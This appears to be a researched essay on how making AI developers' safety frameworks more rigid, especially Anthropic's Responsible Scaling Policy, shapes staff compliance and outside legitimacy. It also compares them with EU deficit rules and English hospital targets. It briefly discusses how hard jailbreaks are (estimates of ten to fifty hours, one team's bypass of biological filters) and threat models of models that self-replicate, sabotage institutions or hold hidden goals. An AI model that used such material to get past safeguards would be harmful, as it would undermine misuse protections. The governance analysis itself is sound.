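# How hardening safety rules affects compliance inside AI developers and their legitimacy outside

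## What safety commitments are and what makes them hard

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By mid-2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write similar policies, according to a primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

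Safety commitments are promises that companies make about their own conduct. Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as voluntary when it rewrote the document in February 2026. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have nevertheless used such policies as a foundation for law, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

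A framework covers only a small part of what can go wrong with AI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four dangers: models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, models that help well-funded teams invent new ones, AI systems that sabotage the institutions relying on them, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields. For each danger, a framework normally includes a capability threshold (the level of model ability at which the developer promises to act), the safeguards the developer promises, and some procedure for testing and deciding.

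AI developers and their critics disagree about how rigid safety commitments should be. Direct evidence comes from a few companies, especially Anthropic, and much of it is self-reported.

### From threshold to safeguard

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Developers often add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment presented if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them late or never. The first group would get real safeguards soon, and the second would give up little beyond the cost of some testing.

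The primer's main example is advice on weapons. A model that could replace an expert adviser could enable far more people to build such weapons. A model reaches the threshold when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon.

Someone then has to find out whether a given model is near that point. Researchers could settle this by recruiting determined people with no relevant expertise, giving half of them the model, and comparing how many in each group succeed, but nobody can safely run that experiment. They can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, or by having a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel and recording where the help matters most. Both take time and money, and in 2024 most testers relied on much cheaper sets of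 chemistry and biology questions that are much easier than the real task. If a model does worse on these questions than a person working without a model, it can hardly replace an expert.

A high test score does not establish that a model is dangerous, since the model may have memorised similar questions. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold.

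Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even store it.

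Anthropic's name for a numbered set of required safeguards is an AI Safety Level (ASL), stricter as the number rises, on a loose analogy with the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The weapons threshold called for ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic described what it was building for that level:

- access controls that vary with how far Anthropic trusts the customer;
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass;
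- a slower and more thorough round of monitoring afterwards;
- a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its restrictions.

Anthropic labelled this description non-binding. In version 3.4, it promises protections at least as robust as its existing ASL-3 measures but warns that the specifics may change. For future levels of capability, it no longer lists controls, an approach it found "overly rigid", and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

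### Who writes, applies and revises the rules

At Anthropic, a few people hold most of the power over the policy. Under version 3.4, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The two also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up by Anthropic to hold the company to its mission.

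There are some checks on this. The board and the trust must themselves approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. Outside review is required if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for a reader to judge it. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

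Applying the policy is largely a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have one sort of hidden and pervasive bad motive, and that harm from such a motive is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. No single test result settles such claims, so the people who sign the report decide whether they hold.

Anthropic has also used its power of revision often, and the RSP has gone through at least nine versions.

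| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with ASLs and a pause commitment |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broader case for safety replaces fixed tests; testing interval goes from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI-research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
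| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; company plans separate from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI-research threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI-research threshold revised again; unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance |

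Five of the nine versions appeared within five months in 2026. Several made only minor changes, but in Version 3.0 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

### Six ways to harden a rule

Hardening a rule means making it more rigid. There are at least six ways to do this, and people who call for "stronger commitments" do not always say which they want.

1. A more precise trigger. In version 3.0 Anthropic tied its AI-research threshold to squeezing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, which are different things. Version 3.1 settled on progress, and version 3.4 has a worked example: if the normal pace is a ninefold gain in a year, a gain of about 81-fold counts as double. Anthropic concedes even so that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

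2. Less discretion. In their early frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular thresholds. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and a range of safeguards, and left itself to match them case by case. A rule of the OpenAI and Anthropic type leaves fewer decisions for the day when a model is waiting.

3. A heavier consequence. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 barred deployment of a model that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards, and barred further development of one that scored "critical". Anthropic went the other way in version 2.0 with models able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Reaching that ability had triggered stricter safeguards, and under the new version it triggered more testing.

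4. A harder revision procedure. A company can require notice, a large majority or somebody else's consent before it loosens a rule. Anthropic requires a board vote and publication no later than the day the change takes effect. It must consult the trust, which is weaker than needing its agreement.

5. Enforcement by outsiders. A regulator who can impose a fine enforces a rule. Anthropic's outside reviewers may publish their disagreement with a Risk Report, but the decision to go ahead remains with the company, so this is scrutiny and falls short of enforcement.

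6. Public defence as untouchable. Here the wording need not change at all. The company's leaders tell staff, customers and legislators that the rule is beyond argument, and each repetition makes a retreat more embarrassing. Anthropic's own description of the RSP, "a living document", sits at the opposite pole.

An invented commitment shows how these come apart. In its soft form, a developer writes:

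> If our tests suggest that a new model could substantially help attackers break into well-defended computer networks, we will consider further safeguards before a wide release. We may revise this policy as we learn more.

In its hard form:

> If a new model breaks into 5 of the 20 practice networks in our published test, we will not release it to anyone until an outside auditor confirms in writing that our safeguards stopped every attack the auditor tried. No executive may waive this rule. We may revise this policy as we learn more.

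The trigger is more precise because a count replaces "substantially help". Executives have less discretion because "consider" is gone and they cannot grant exceptions. The consequence is heavier because a blocked release replaces possible further safeguards, and an outsider must now sign before the release can happen. The revision procedure, however, is unchanged, so a board that finds the auditor inconvenient can remove the auditor's role and release the model the next day without breaking any rule. To close that gap, the developer would have to add, for example, that any loosening takes effect only after six months and with the consent of an independent trust. Neither text includes public defence, which would be present if the chief executive told a parliamentary committee that the company would sooner close than change the rule.

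Real commitments also mix strict promises with room for revision. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained both a promise to pause and a promise to update the policy regularly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Nine months later, Anthropic replaced that policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can answer that it always meant the policy to change. Both sides can cite the text, which is roughly what one should expect when a document contains both a strict promise and a free right to revise it.

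A more recent case is the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive announced in November 2026, in an essay quoted at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The length of the period is exact, but Anthropic adopted the rule "as an experiment", and on a natural reading Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. The company may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and the essay recommends 60 to 90 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time.

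The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are similarly precise, but missing them has almost no consequence. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build by 1 January 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which rewards people who find them. Anthropic itself judged the result, and reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026. If it had missed the goal, it would only have had to admit this publicly.

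### Compliance, legitimacy and authority

We cannot tell how people will treat a rule from how hard it is. Internal compliance is how far people at a developer follow a rule's purpose as well as its wording, and they can follow one without the other. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, which broke the rule's wording. Anthropic claimed that the delay had made the tests better, so it may have served the rule's purpose, although we have only Anthropic's word for that.

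External legitimacy is how far outsiders accept a developer's rules, and its right to make them, as proper. Compliance does not guarantee it. Anthropic could observe its 14-day wait exactly and Häggström would still think the wait hopelessly inadequate. He is a single critic, and he wants the race to stop altogether, so his view cannot be taken as representative of outsiders in general.

A rule has authority when people follow it because it is the rule, without arguing over its merits each time. Suppose a team finds, a week before launch, that its model is over a safety threshold. If the rule has authority, the team delays the launch and discusses safeguards. Otherwise, the team debates whether the threshold was ever sensible, and complies only if the debate happens to come out in the rule's favor.

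One view of hardening is that rigid rules work because they leave less room for motivated reasoning. People with a product to ship will tend to find it safe whenever "safe" is open to interpretation, and a numerical threshold set before anyone knows which product it will delay prevents this. The opposing view is that rigid rules provoke evasion and backlash and eventually collapse. Staff satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose, critics attack a rule they have no means of amending, and when the burden becomes too great the company drops the rule instead of adjusting it. Both views could be right, because the first is mostly about vague triggers and wide discretion, and the second is mostly about heavy consequences and rules that nobody can revise. A developer could in principle make the trigger more precise and keep the revision procedure workable, and evidence that one form of hardening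 succeeds or fails may be a poor guide to the others.

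## How a costly threshold drives safeguards and distorts risk assessment

A developer that has promised expensive safeguards at a threshold can keep its word by building them in time or by concluding that its model has not reached the threshold. The second option is usually cheaper, and the conclusion may also be true, so outsiders have trouble telling an honest finding from a convenient one. Anthropic built the safeguards for ASL-3. For the level above, one of its staff describes heavy pressure to conclude that the threshold has not been reached.

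### What it took to build ASL-3

Much of the work on ASL-3 went into stopping jailbreaks. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a jailbreak that worked across many questions, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company promised to change that where people seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

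Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the resulting classifiers work. Staff first sorted uses of the model into forbidden ones, harmless ones, and legitimate ones that are close to forbidden. They then generated artificial questions and answers of each kind and trained language models on them to block the forbidden ones. The classifiers check both the user's question and the model's reply in real time, so an attacker has to get past them as well as the model's own training to refuse. At launch they covered only biological weapons.

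Anthropic expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and accepted that a user might still extract a single fact.

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers in a public challenge with eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four obtained answers to all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed are smaller and less likely to block innocent requests, but it warns that they may be easier to get past.

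Outsiders think the obstacle is smaller. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, commented on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an insider's essay about the policy. He guessed that jailbreaking any current model would take about ten hours of effort, though he had spent only about five hours thinking about it. In the same discussion, a researcher whose team had bypassed the biological filters estimated that this took about 40 person-hours, and added that a patch had followed. On this evidence, a skilled attacker needs days of work to get past the classifiers, where a copied prompt was once enough. The classifiers probably would not stop a determined group with its own experts.

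Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have built the classifiers without the RSP. He writes that researchers prioritized them largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, later advised Anthropic on carrying out its own, and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job, and Karnofsky puts more weight on the rest:

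- engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and adjust those systems whenever the classifiers changed;
- other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption;
- somebody had to make sure that partner companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers.

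The people involved had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met them regularly and could point to a goal the company had publicly announced. Karnofsky expects that without that goal, some teams would have made the effort and others would not. A safeguard of this kind fails if any team neglects its part.

This is what people mean when they call a safety framework a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky saw the work from inside, so his account deserves weight. But we can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no RSP, and he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic notes that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. They may have been imitating Anthropic or responding to their own frameworks, so their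 example doesn't show whether Anthropic would have built its classifiers without the RSP.

The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Anthropic put in place more than 100 controls against the theft of model weights. The most distinctive was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that imposing the limit had a side benefit, because staff had to work out how data was flowing out of the company's systems.

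A forcing function can produce a lot of work on its chosen target, even when that target is the wrong one. Karnofsky thinks the limit was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from dull, general improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed over whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders.

### Why Anthropic acted without proof

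Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

The wording of the policy explains part of this. Anthropic had to apply the higher standard to any model that reached the threshold and to any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it, so doubt about a model was enough to require safeguards. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below, but it had improved on proxy tests for biological tasks. Opus 4 did clearly better again, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic would have needed more time to establish whether Opus 4 was still far enough below the threshold.

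Preparation had also made caution easier. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to launch its next leading model with the stronger protections even if it didn't need them, because it wanted practice. Before any model required them, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased system. Anthropic had therefore done much of the work by the time Opus 4 was ready. It expected the classifiers to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it could exempt vetted customers. It also kept the right to switch the safeguards off if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

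Anthropic also had room to interpret the standard, which called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It considered stricter readings, such as safeguards that always work or that cover every path however unlikely, and rejected them as disproportionate. Requiring perfection would indeed have been unworkable, but Anthropic was still deciding how strict its own test would be. Under a stricter reading, activating ASL-3 as a precaution would have been much more burdensome.

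### Pressure at the next level

The thresholds above ASL-3 imposed heavier burdens. They included CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI development.

Anthropic left the matching safeguards vague. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, although its public policy still did not define it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

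According to Karnofsky, people at the company nonetheless understood roughly what the thresholds would require: protecting the model's weights against state-backed hackers, and perhaps also preventing them from jailbreaking the model. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready by then only if it paused, possibly for years, or adopted security so strict that it would slow the company about as much. He cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

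He writes that staff no longer felt the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. They could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Some of Karnofsky's colleagues seem to have been more hopeful. In a comment on his essay, Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers, was on track, and would pause if it failed. He says he told them this was impossible and they dismissed him. His report is second-hand, and he is a critic of the company, but it suggests that "unreachable" was Karnofsky's own judgement, which not all the staff shared.

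If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed either line, its own policy would require a pause or slowdown, which could badly damage the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would do the public little good. When assessing risk, he therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

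Karnofsky has an interest in saying that the old policy was warping people's judgement, because he had been pushing to replace it since February 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. But it is also awkward for the company he advises when he says that its safety assessments were under pressure to come out a certain way, and he accepts part of the blame for having promoted such commitments. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, but his assurance that it changed nothing is weaker, because people under pressure are badly placed to judge how much it has affected them.

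He concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable. In a five-kilometre race, he says, he runs faster when chasing his personal record than when chasing the world record. Anthropic had set its ASL-4 goals by asking what would make the risk low, without asking what its staff could do. However, if a target is chosen for being achievable, outsiders learn little from it about what would be safe.

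Karnofsky also believes that the RSP's force came mostly from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and less from the threat of a halt. If he is right, the pause commitment added little to the effort on safeguards while doing a good deal to distort risk assessment. Nobody can check this from the ASL-3 episode, because the pause commitment was in force throughout.

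### The zone of ambiguity

This pressure matters more because tests often do not give clear answers, a problem Anthropic has encountered and describes as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too easy for a pass to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after Anthropic switched on ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

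Karnofsky expects a long stage in which a developer can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped work on its own during this stage would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

Even a test with a numerical cut-off leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a CBRN-4 trial in which experts with doctorates used the model to plan a demanding piece of virology, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning a written plan into physical work. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the result.

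Still, the average had been 8.4 with Opus 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, so the old threshold was no longer far away. The groups had different amounts of time, so the trend is rough. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic moved the threshold because the experts were right, because the models were getting close to it, or both.

### The finding on Claude Opus 4.6

The harder decision in February 2026 concerned a different threshold, AI R&D-4. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company's automated tests no longer helped, because Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. In one, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had set the pass mark at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved 427-fold with an experimental set-up.

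Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16. On 10 February Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

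METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. One of them never directly answered the question, so "none out of 16" was inaccurate.

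METR found this evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five employees, although it had read only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. The blogger thezvi reached a similar verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*, arguing that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3. He also wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down", but that every other developer's system is worse.

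This episode does not prove Karnofsky's account, because the pressure he describes concerned CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote that report anyway. It had promised to do so when it launched the previous model, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement about capability. The survey shows how uncertain a finding can become in the zone of ambiguity, but not that the burden of declaring the threshold crossed distorted this one.

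### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a costly threshold can affect a developer's decision when the evidence is this soft. Suppose a developer must decide whether to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Declaring leads to a loss of C, from delay and safeguards, whether or not the model is dangerous. Staying silent leads to a loss of H if the model has crossed. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the model has crossed.

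Staying silent then has an expected cost of p × H, and declaring costs C, so the developer does better to declare when p is greater than C/H. If H is 100 and p is 30% on the evidence, silence has an expected cost of 30.

| Cost of declaring (C) | Cut-off (C/H) | Decision at p = 30% | What "not crossed" tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | Declare | The probability is at most 5% |
| 60 | 60% | Stay silent | The probability is at most 60% |

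The model and the evidence are the same in both rows, and nobody has lied or miscalculated. But a reader who sees "not crossed" in the first row learns that the model is very probably below the threshold, while a reader who sees it in the second row learns almost nothing.

When one yes-or-no statement both describes the risk and requires action, the cost of acting distorts the description. How likely a model is to be dangerous does not depend on what the safeguards cost, though it is sensible to demand more evidence before taking a more expensive step. A developer could avoid this distortion by publishing its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous and explaining its decision separately. The Risk Reports in Anthropic's current policy go some way toward this. The drawback is that a developer could publish an estimate of 30% and carry on without breaking any rule.

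Two changes to the example make the problem worse by raising the cut-off. First, strangers would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model, and a developer that counts only a quarter of H will have a cut-off of 20% when it should be 5%. Second, a pause might prevent only half the harm because competitors carry on. With C at 60, the cut-off then becomes 60/50, or 120%, and the developer stays silent even when it is certain the model is dangerous. This is roughly a numerical version of Karnofsky's objection to pausing alone.

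The example also assumes that the developer estimates p honestly, but the people who estimate p usually know C. They choose which tests to run, where to set the cutoff and which surprising results to check, and each choice can slightly bias the estimate without anybody noticing.

### Deficit limits and hospital targets

The only direct evidence from AI developers is one insider's testimony and a few published assessments. Economists and public administration researchers have measured the same mechanism in settings with more data.

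European Union rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of national income, and governments that exceed the limit can face sanctions. In *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?*, Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006) tested whether governments met the limit by hiding deficits. A government's debt should grow each year by roughly the amount of its deficit, and they studied the differences, called stock-flow adjustments. Suppose a government borrows 4% of national income and records a quarter of that borrowing as buying shares in a state company. It reports a deficit of 3%, but its debt rises by 4%.

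Von Hagen and Wolff compared deficits and stock-flow adjustments across the fifteen countries in the EU before 2004. They found that the rules had led governments to substitute these adjustments for reported deficits. The substitution was especially strong for the part of the deficit that came from recessions, when cutting spending or raising taxes hurts most. This matches the worked example, in which distortion increases when the consequences of admitting the truth are worse. But stock-flow adjustments also have innocent causes, such as movements in exchange rates, so the pattern doesn't prove that any particular government manipulated its figures. The deficit limits also took effect in the same years as the preparations for the euro, which makes their separate effect harder to isolate.

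Hospital targets in England had both effects. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave health service organisations up to three stars a year, largely for meeting targets, and managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) brought together official statistics, audits and surveys from the period. One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

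Some of that improvement was real, but the reported figures overstated it. Hospitals reported meeting the four-hour target for 96% of patients in 2004–05, but in an independent survey of patients the share was 77%. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and auditors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. The services also decided which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%, a difference that variation between patients can't easily explain.

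That last discretion is the closest parallel to a capability threshold, because the organisation facing the target also decided which cases it applied to. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the total improvement was genuine, since nobody had systematically audited the figures. They also had no comparison group of English hospitals that were not subject to the target.

Neither study transfers directly to AI developers. Governments and hospitals answered to rules that others had imposed, while Anthropic wrote its own, and many of its staff joined because they worry about the harm in question. These differences should make the company more willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. But a developer's errors are harder to detect. Von Hagen and Wolff could check deficits against debt, and the patients' survey provided a check on the hospitals. When a developer wrongly rules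 out a dangerous capability, there is no second record that would reveal the mistake. The closest equivalent for Opus 4.6 was METR's observation that months of public use had produced no sign of automated research, and that kind of check is available only after release.

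## How staff follow, bend or work around a rigid rule

A developer avoids the burden of a safeguard if it finds its model is below the threshold. When a rule does apply, the people subject to it can still escape that burden in several ways. These differ in how serious they are and in what would prevent them, though critics tend to call them all evasion.

### Four kinds of evasion

Suppose a developer promises to test its best model for dangerous abilities every three months and to publish the results. Its staff could escape the promise by:

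- Open breach. The team finishes late or skips a round.
- Meeting the letter only. The team tests on time, but prompts the model so carelessly that the results reveal little about what it can do.
- A convenient reading. A much better model is ready, and managers decide that it counts as an update to the old one, so the old results still cover it.
- Amending the rule just before it binds. A week before the deadline, the board changes three months to six.

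An open breach is the easiest to prove, while careless testing is the hardest to spot because the paperwork is complete. When staff read a rule in a convenient way, the dispute is about wording, and both sides may be sincere. The company may be entirely within its rights to amend a rule, and the amendment may correct a real mistake, so critics can usually point only to its timing.

Making one way of avoiding a rule harder can encourage another. Precise wording leaves staff less room to interpret a rule in their own favor, but it also lets them see exactly how little they can do and still comply. A demanding revision procedure prevents late amendments, but a team that cannot amend an unworkable rule may break or reinterpret it. Breaches can therefore become rarer without safety improving.

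A rule's rigidity caused a lapse if the same people would have acted more safely under a looser rule. If they would have done the same thing, the rigid rule only made their conduct visible.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Their argument has four steps:

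1. An organisation depends on outsiders for money, staff and permission to operate. Outsiders judge it partly by whether it has the structures that a respectable organisation of its kind is supposed to have.
2. The organisation adopts those structures, whether or not they help with the work.
3. The structures get in the way, because the rules are general while the work varies from day to day and has to be done efficiently.
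4. Dropping the rules would lose the organisation its outside support, and applying them strictly would harm the work. It therefore keeps the rules but loosens their connection to the work. It leaves goals vague, trusts professionals to use their judgement and avoids close inspection.

This can happen without anyone lying. Managers can believe in the policy, and staff can believe they are following it, as long as nobody checks very carefully.

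In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second gap, between means and ends, in which an organisation faithfully carries out a policy that does little for its stated purpose. They argue that this gap becomes more common as outsiders demand audits and measurements. An auditor can check whether staff completed a procedure much more easily than whether the procedure did any good.

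For safety frameworks, this suggests that outside checking will mostly close the gap between policy and practice. Anthropic's annual outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so reviewers could find a skipped test but would pass a useless test that was run on time.

Both works are theoretical, and neither shows how common decoupling is among AI developers. The closest thing to a measurement is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), which examined eight promises that AI companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest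 at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that protects its weights very well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, and Wang and colleagues note that security may be a good reason for silence. The scores therefore measure how well companies documented their promises, not how often they broke them. Still, the promises were loosely worded and carried no penalty, and the public record of compliance is poor. Outsiders can therefore be unable to tell whether anyone follows a rule even when the rule is flexible.

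### Why people follow workplace rules

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when a rigid rule requires a safeguard that seems unreasonable to the people who have to build it, they may work hard to satisfy the rule's wording but neglect its spirit.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one person, the agent, decides how much to give to another, the principal. The agent starts with 120 units, and the principal receives two units for each one the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal may impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if there were no minimum and exactly the minimum if there were one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one.

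Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the study, found that most principals imposed no minimum, which suggests that many anticipated this reaction.

The effect on the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall as the minimum became stricter. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose half the agents are selfish and the other half would give 40 units freely but only 25 if controlled.

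| Minimum | Selfish agents give | Generous agents give | Average gift | Principal receives on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 45 |

A low minimum offends the generous agents as much as a high one does, but it gets very little out of the selfish agents. A high minimum gets enough from them to make up for offending the generous ones. If safety rules worked the same way, the worst rule would be one that was strictly enforced but required little.

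Later experiments suggest that the loss of goodwill is real but smaller. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a medium minimum and subtitled their note "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions with 476 students, using low and medium minimums. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found them usually too small to cancel the benefits. A rigid rule is therefore likely to cause some resentment, but the resentment may not outweigh what the rule achieves.

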